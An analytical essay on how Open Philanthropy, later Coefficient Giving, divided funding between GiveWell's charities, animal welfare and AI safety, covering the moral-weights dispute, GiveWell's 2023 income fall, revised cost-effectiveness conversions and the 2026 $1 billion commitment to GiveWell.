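The review of the split also delayed work that Open Philanthropy already liked. In March 2023 it was about to look for someone to run a programme on lead poisoning, which affects about half of all children in low- and middle-income countries. It held off because it didn't know what the budget would be, and didn't give the work its own budget line until six months later. Berger called the wider delay, which had begun in 2021, a mistake.

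### The objection from farm animal welfare

Some readers thought Open Philanthropy was comparing GiveWell with the wrong alternative. Simnegar (2023), in *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, argued that the best animal campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. That estimate relied on moral weights from Rethink Priorities, a research group Open Philanthropy had paid to study the question. Simnegar wanted animal welfare to receive most of the money outside the longtermist portfolio, up from an average of 17%.

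Emily Oehlsen, who led GHW grantmaking, replied that Open Philanthropy's estimate of the gap was "within one order of magnitude, not three". Open Philanthropy gave animals lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities did and assumed a narrower range between a chicken's best and worst states. It also expected the next dollar for animals to do about a fifth as much good as the average dollar in an earlier analysis of corporate campaigns, because it had already funded many of the strongest campaigns. Oehlsen considered a tenfold gap within the margin of error. She was also unsure whether Open Philanthropy should try to equalise returns between animals and people.

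She didn't say which side was ahead, but she was correcting a claim that animals were 1,000 times ahead, so her estimate probably also favoured animals, by less than ten times. That could still be consistent with Karnofsky's defence of spreading the money, since in his example concentrating it is better only above a factor of nine. But the contrast with GiveWell is awkward, because Open Philanthropy was worrying about a gap of 0–30% within human-focused work while leaving alone a possible gap of several times between animals and people. Worldview diversification permits this, but it makes the division of money depend heavily on which causes the funder chooses to treat as separate worldviews.

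#### Moral weights

The carefully argued doubts about Rethink Priorities' numbers came from the researcher Carl Shulman, who was speaking for himself. His complaint was that the answer changes with the species whose value is held fixed. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to count for half as much as a human or for a thousandth as much:

- If a human counts as 1, the chicken's expected value is about 0.25, so a human is worth four chickens.
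- If a chicken counts as 1, the human's expected value is (2 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 501 chickens.

The beliefs are the same, but the ratios differ by a factor of about 125. Shulman thought Rethink Priorities had largely predetermined its conclusion by holding the human value fixed. His objection is a good reason to distrust a factor of 1,000, but it doesn't show that GiveWell's charities are better. Shulman himself liked extra spending on animals because so few other donors pay for it.

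The funder's own older guesses also don't settle whether the campaigns do more good than GiveWell's charities. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the October 2023 announcement, combined Karnofsky's 2016 figures with a range of moral weights for chickens that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had guessed in 2018. The campaigns came out between half as good as GiveWell's charities and 100,000 times as good. Grilo first wrote that the campaigns were better under almost any plausible assumption, then softened this to "most" when another reader pointed out that GiveWell's charities were better at the low end of the range.

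#### Certainty and capacity to absorb money

Some readers preferred GiveWell because its evidence is stronger. Trials can measure whether a bednet programme prevents malaria, but it is harder to know how hens would have fared without a campaign. Strong evidence matters more to a donor who wants confidence that each gift did some good than to Open Philanthropy, which says it is willing to fund many failures for a few large successes.

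Another reader worried that a sum like GiveWell's $300 million could distort a small movement run by activists. Grilo answered that four recommended animal charities still had funding gaps. But the gaps he listed add up to only about $13 million a year, which supports giving animal charities millions more rather than moving GiveWell's whole allocation to them. Simnegar's proposal to increase the money over several years deals with this better, since new organisations would have time to form. When Grilo raised the issue again in March 2024, Open Philanthropy referred him to Oehlsen's reply as the best summary of its current thinking.

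### What happened to the split and to AI spending

Berger announced the review's result in March 2024. Open Philanthropy would keep its higher bar for catastrophic-risk grants and try to roughly double spending on them over the next few years, if it could find enough good ones. Funding for GiveWell's recommendations would stay at $100 million a year, while spending on in-house GHW programmes would hold steady or grow. Berger gave no new percentages and said only that the plans were within the range Open Philanthropy had communicated before. He expected to revisit the plans before the end of 2026.

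His reasoning compared returns across the portfolios more directly than worldview diversification might suggest. He assumed logarithmic returns, so the loss of FTX's money made marginal catastrophic-risk grants look more than twice as good. Rapid progress in AI had also raised his estimate of the stakes, and governments had become more willing to act. One reader had already suggested in 2023 that the commitment to worldview diversification looked "much watered down". Open Philanthropy seems to have kept a separate bar for each portfolio while using rough comparisons of value to shift money between portfolios.

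The growth in AI grants came later. The AI and biosecurity figures below are from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The AI column covers technical safety, security and building up the field.

| Year | GiveWell's recommendations | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $100 million | $351 million | $65 million |
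| 2026 | $1 billion | over $1 billion (projected in September) | over $150 million (by September) |

AI safety and biosecurity together received $416 million in 2025, roughly 40% of the total of just over $1 billion reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). All longtermist work had received 30% of funding through 2022. The two shares are only loosely comparable, because the 2025 total includes more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

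In that letter, published in March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations that could use more money later. But in August alone, the AI teams committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. They had come to expect transformative AI sooner, and they wanted the field to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. They also made larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and most grants now needed approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

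By September, staff time was the main limit on the AI and biosecurity work. Direct competition with global health had also eased, since Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced faster spending across the global health portfolio in 2026 and 2027. Berger had written in March that some budget decisions between worldviews were still zero-sum. For those decisions, outsiders can see that the bar for global health and wellbeing grants fell from about 2,000x to 1,000x in July, but they have no comparable number for AI safety, where the bar still depends on judging which past grants a new one resembles.

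## What the changes did to GiveWell, and why the funding returned

Before November 2021, GiveWell had no firm figure to plan on. Open Philanthropy had a rough plan to give 10% of its eventual total to GiveWell's recommendations, but it also wanted, in principle, to fund everything GiveWell found above the bar. Berger wrote that this made planning hard for GiveWell and could force the two organisations to keep their separate methods of estimating cost-effectiveness constantly aligned. He hoped that announcing annual sums in advance would let GiveWell hire, begin long investigations, and lower its own bar early if the money justified it.

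GiveWell acted on the plan at once. It aimed to direct $1 billion a year by 2025 (GiveWell 2021). GiveWell explained in April 2023 that this target assumed $500 million a year from Open Philanthropy and roughly $450 million from everyone else. It had extended Open Philanthropy's tentative plan to 2025 as a best guess, and it later regretted publishing the target without a range. In *Update on GiveWell's strategy*, Arjmand (2022) told GiveWell's board that the research team had grown from 22 to 29 in a year. The team aimed to find $750 million of good grants in 2022, rising to $1.5 billion in 2025.

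### The rollover that mostly disappeared

In late 2021 GiveWell expected to raise up to $560 million that year, but to find only $400 million of grants that would do at least eight times as much good per dollar as giving people cash (8x). It planned to spend about $50 million of the remaining $160 million on grants between 5x and 8x and hold the other $110 million rather than give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash and so scores 1x by definition. If a 5x grant was likely to turn up within a year or two, holding a dollar for that grant would do five times as much good as giving it to GiveDirectly.

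*GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (Beasley, 2021) reported a backlash, with GiveDirectly among the critics. GiveWell had recently told donors that it couldn't find uses for the money, but the promise of money helped it find them, and by March 2022 it had spent about $280 million of Open Philanthropy's $300 million, leaving only about $20 million. Arjmand explained that an urgent target had changed how researchers worked. They made large first grants where they would once have started small. For example, GiveWell granted Malaria Consortium $28 million for bednets, having previously funded it only for preventive malaria drugs.

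In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's July 2022 post, Berger took some responsibility for GiveWell's funding gap. He thought that the $500 million plan and the rollover announcement had led some people to hold off on donating, and that Open Philanthropy should have stressed how tentative the plan was. GiveWell expressed less concern in *Assorted updates*, a paper for its board. Most donors it spoke to had understood the decision, though some gave less, and some gave more in 2022 once they heard that money was short. GiveWell couldn't say how much it had lost in donations, but concluded that it had made too big a deal of the rollover, even given what it knew at the time.

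### The fall in income

GiveWell's metrics report for 2023 confirms the size of the drop. The later rows come from GiveWell's 2024 report and GiveWell (2026). Each year runs from February to January.

| Year | Funds raised | From Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Funds directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $603 million | $350 million | $439 million |
| 2023 | $355 million | $100 million | $216 million |
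| 2024 | $415 million | $100 million | $397 million |
| 2025 | $616 million | $100 million | $427 million |

The fall in GiveWell's funding in 2023 came entirely from Open Philanthropy, whose contribution dropped by $250 million while the total dropped by $248 million. Other donors gave about $253 million in 2022 and $255 million in 2023, though GiveWell had hoped for $330 million from them. Identifiable new donors gave $20 million, down from $41 million the year before, while returning donors gave 13% more. A commenter on *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023* wondered whether the FTX scandal had put new donors off, but nobody in the comments had much evidence.

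The funds GiveWell directed fell by 51%, while the funds it raised fell by 41%. Grants to its top charities fell from about $343 million to $102 million, though a change in how GiveWell classified some charities may explain a little of this. Grants to other programmes rose slightly. GiveWell could have spent more, since it raised $139 million more than it directed in 2023, and about $146 million from Open Philanthropy's earlier commitments was still unused.

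GiveWell held this money back to keep its bar steady. It had raised the bar from 6x to 10x in 2022, when it first lowered its expectations. In August 2023, it told its board that it had also become more hesitant about grants of around $100 million. It argued that funding 10x grants two years running does more good than lowering the bar to 8x in the first year and having no money for 10x grants in the second. A steady bar also spares charities from developing a programme that GiveWell then rejects because it has raised the bar.

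By November 2024 GiveWell had made this a policy. It had previously tried to finish each year with nothing left, and now wanted to start each year with enough money for all of that year's grants. To show what was at stake, it estimated that $200 million would avert about 13,000 deaths at 5x and about 26,000 at 10x. It counted $527 million as available at the start of 2024, including the full $300 million that Open Philanthropy had committed in October 2023. The $527 million is probably too high, since GiveWell had already directed $57 million of the $300 million in 2023, according to the metrics report.

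### An exit that Open Philanthropy reversed

Open Philanthropy spread the $300 million over three years because it felt an obligation to GiveWell and the charities, wanted large changes to be reasonably gradual, and wanted time to check whether its own grants really were better than GiveWell's. It warned that if the gap proved real and lasting, this "could be our final large-scale commitment to GiveWell's recommendations".

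GiveWell took the warning seriously, calling the money an "exit grant" and leaving Open Philanthropy out of its plans after that. It had earlier forecast a roughly 25% chance of getting as little as $5 million in 2024 and again in 2025.

In hindsight, GiveWell saved too much. It lowered its bar to 8x in November 2025 and to 6x in 2026, so some grants that it considered too weak in 2023 would qualify today. GiveWell could hardly have known that its bar would fall, and saving was a sensible response to a funder that might leave. But the funder's unpredictability still led GiveWell to hold back money it could have granted, and the annual commitments don't show this.

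GiveWell's search for other donors went better, though slowly. It aimed to raise $500 million a year from them by 2025. Other donors gave about $516 million that year, based on subtracting Coefficient Giving's $100 million from the total. That was twice the 2023 amount.

### The 2025 renewal and the new exchange rate

Coefficient Giving renewed its support in December 2025 with $175 million for 2026, a little over 10% of its expected giving that year. GiveWell hadn't expected any support past 2025. The funding returned partly because Good Ventures' assets had recovered and it wanted to spend faster, but the biggest reason was that GiveWell's marginal grants now looked about as good as Coefficient Giving's own.

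The funding returned partly because GiveWell had raised less than expected. In April 2023, its median forecast was that it would raise $421 million from other donors in 2024. It raised $307 million, so more of its strong grants still needed a funder. Coefficient Giving gave much more weight to another reason, a change in how it converted GiveWell's scores into its own units.

In 2022 GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had assessed samples of each other's grants. GiveWell marks down uncertain evidence more heavily, but it also counts more side benefits, such as the extra income that healthier people earn. Overall, the same grants scored 18% higher under Open Philanthropy's method than under GiveWell's. Open Philanthropy therefore multiplied GiveWell's scores by 1.18 when comparing them with its own.

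They repeated the exercise in 2025 with new grants and different researchers. They still agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, for which Coefficient Giving's estimates were 1.11 times GiveWell's. For Coefficient Giving's grants the ratio was about 3, up from 1.27 in 2022. Many of those grants pay for research or policy work, where staff have to guess the chance of success and how long any benefit would last. GiveWell's researchers were more sceptical of these guesses. Coefficient Giving weighted both sides' views equally and raised the factor to 1.6.

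The second correction concerns health. Coefficient Giving values health 25% more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell does. If a share *s* of a grant's benefits comes from health, its score should rise by a factor of 1 + 0.25*s*. Coefficient Giving had assumed a share of 50% for GiveWell's portfolio, and raised this to 77% in 2024 after reviewing a sample of grants:

- at 50%, the factor is 1 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 1.125;
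- at 77%, it is 1 + 0.25 × 0.77 = 1.1925.

Together, the two corrections make GiveWell's grants look 44% better:

(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1.1925 ÷ 1.125) = 1.356 × 1.06 ≈ 1.44

Nearly all of this comes from the first correction, which is the less well supported of the two. Coefficient Giving didn't show how it got from 1.11 and 3 to 1.6. The geometric mean of the two 2022 ratios is about 1.19, close to the 1.18 it used then, but the same method gives 1.8 for 2025. Using 1.8 would have made the upgrade about 62%. GiveWell's researchers were also in an awkward position, since their employer stood to gain if they rated the funder's own grants poorly.

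GiveWell put less weight on the comparison because it thought estimates for speculative work depend so much on assumptions nobody can pin down that they are hard to use for choosing between approaches. This is a fair objection to the ratio of 3, but it applies equally to the comparison that had counted against GiveWell in 2023.

With the new factors, 9x in GiveWell's units equals roughly 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's. GiveWell's 2023 bar of 10x would therefore equal about 2,200x, slightly above Open Philanthropy's bar of about 2,100x, whereas the old conversion put it at only about 1,540x. This removes most of the case for leaving altogether. It doesn't mean that $100 million a year was far too little, because 10x was GiveWell's bar after it had adjusted to the cut.

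Coefficient Giving also had less quantitative reasons. GiveWell's work produces relatively clear evidence of success or failure, so GiveWell can keep improving. Berger also saw value in backing safer, well-evidenced health programmes alongside Coefficient Giving's riskier bets, as a modest form of worldview diversification. Otis Reid, who wrote the announcement with him, thought the comparison of returns already captured those benefits. The two disagreed about this again in July 2026.

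### Why $175 million became $1 billion

By July 2026, Coefficient Giving expected Good Ventures and other donors to give much more to global health in the future. New donors will probably fund many of the cheapest ways to save lives, so Good Ventures' money should do more good if it is spent before they arrive. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use much larger sums.

Coefficient Giving didn't name the volatile assets behind this forecast. Lewars (2026), in *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, took them to be AI wealth, which seems right. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. When a reader asked whether the US government's aid cuts were the real reason for the funding, Lewars replied that the announcement didn't mention them, but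 that they would have left more good grants unfunded.

Expecting more money, Coefficient Giving halved its bar for global health and wellbeing to 1,000x, or roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell had already lowered its own bar from 8x to 6x, so its weakest grants looked about a third more cost-effective than Coefficient Giving's weakest. This was a reason to send GiveWell more money. Coefficient Giving said that if GiveWell's bar stayed higher, it would consider raising its own bar or directing more money to GiveWell.

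Good Ventures had wanted to spend faster for years. In July, Coefficient Giving listed this as a third factor, behind expected funding and AI. By November, Reid described Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give faster as the main reason for the next increase. The models still matter, but the couple's preference seems to matter more than it did in 2022.

#### The AI argument

The prospect of transformative AI also gave Coefficient Giving a reason to spend its health money sooner. If transformative AI arrives and people manage it safely, it could make the world so much richer that far fewer people need aid. Money saved for health grants in the 2040s might then do little good. The case for spending a fixed health budget now is stronger if transformative AI is more likely or would arrive sooner.

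As a rough calculation, a dollar saved for ten years at a 7% return becomes $1.97. If there is a 5% chance each year that the need disappears, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that it still exists after ten years, so the saved dollar is worth about $1.18 in expectation. If the annual chance is 10%, the saved dollar is worth $0.69. Saving is therefore better than giving the dollar now only in the first case, before counting any other reason to wait or hurry.

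Berger and Reid have different AI timelines, and they called the implications for global health "more nuanced" than those for AI safety. Faster growth would also have to reach the families who now depend on free bednets. Coefficient Giving treated the argument about AI as secondary, which seems about right.

### Whether the surge repeats the mistake of 2021

A one-year surge in funding could lead GiveWell and its charities to expand in expectation of money that may not come again, as they did in 2021. The risk may be greater now because, as Lewars pointed out, the same volatile source of wealth affects both GiveWell and its largest funder.

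Coefficient Giving replied in September 2026 that it would rather act on its best information and correct course later than let uncertainty stop it. If the wave of donors comes, it will need organisations that can spend the money well, and those take years to build. Future funding depends on what the assets are worth, how much of their value goes to philanthropy soon, and how much of that goes to global health and wellbeing. If each is half of what Coefficient Giving expects, the total will be an eighth of the expected amount. But it thought funding was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. *What if the third wave is a puddle?* is more pessimistic, arguing that falling company valuations could easily reduce the new donations to very little.

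The reply is strong for one-off grants such as a bednet campaign, which saves lives whether or not anyone pays for another. It is weaker for staff, clinics and programmes that need new money every year. GiveWell is also in better shape than in 2021, with a reserve and twice as much income from other donors, which strengthens the reply.

The extra $3.5 billion announced in November gives charities longer notice than the phrase "one-off surge" suggested. But the commitment for GiveWell's general grantmaking ends with 2027 and the malaria money ends with 2028, so the drop that charities feared in 2027 could just be delayed by a year or two.

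Other donors again have a reason to wait. Lewars advised people who give thousands of dollars to carry on, and those who give millions to build up other organisations instead. He disclosed that he manages a fund that could benefit. Commenting on a post about the same grant, a GiveWell employee objected that people had assumed GiveWell could place only $500–600 million in 2026, and said it had roughly doubled its plans once more money appeared. Lewars answered that he would still bet on GiveWell granting less than it received. GiveWell's record supports his view, since it raised about $510 million more than it directed between 2022 and 2025. Coefficient Giving advised donors to give now, because GiveWell and its charities need the capacity.

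### What GiveWell has done with the money

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reported that its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years. By the middle of 2026, GiveWell had committed over $400 million, about as much as in all of 2025, and it expected to approach or exceed $1 billion by the end of the year. About $50 million of the early grants filled gaps left by cuts to foreign aid.

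Much of the new money is going to malaria:

- **Bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo:** $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell's largest grant ever. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, reported that it will pay for 92 million nets over three years and avert an estimated 67,000 deaths, or one for about $4,100. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving shared the cost.
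- **Bednets in Nigeria:** $62.6 million to Malaria Consortium for more than 16 million nets in four states.
- **Vaccines:** up to $214 million for the malaria programme of Gavi (2026), an alliance that helps poorer countries vaccinate children.
- **National malaria programmes:** an initial $55 million for African countries, announced in The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026). The Global Fund is the largest international funder of malaria work. The partnership will concentrate on fewer, harder-hit countries than the Global Fund's usual grants, and will pay only for programmes above GiveWell's bar.

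The Congo grant scores about 16x, far above the 6x bar. GiveWell estimated that lowering the bar from 8x to 6x would add only about $90 million of grants in 2026, about a tenth of the total it expected. As in 2022, that increase is far smaller than Open Philanthropy's returns curve implies. So far, most of the growth has come from more staff looking for bigger grants, which supports Coefficient Giving's argument for building capacity early.

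Spending this fast could also make it harder to check results. Fortify Health, which adds iron to flour in India, received $10.2 million of the new funding. In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), its chief executive welcomed the commitment but feared that a funder spending quickly would neglect slow monitoring and favour large charities that can absorb money quickly. Blood tests can take up to a year to show whether fortified flour has reduced anaemia. The chief executive also cited Dispensers for Safe Water, a chlorination programme to which Open Philanthropy had granted up to $64.7 million in 2022, as an example of how a programme can do much less good in practice than in GiveWell's model.

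The Against Malaria Foundation may soon depend more directly on AI wealth. The foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that Coefficient Giving had promised it future shares from those investments, so part of its income for bednets will rise and fall with their value.
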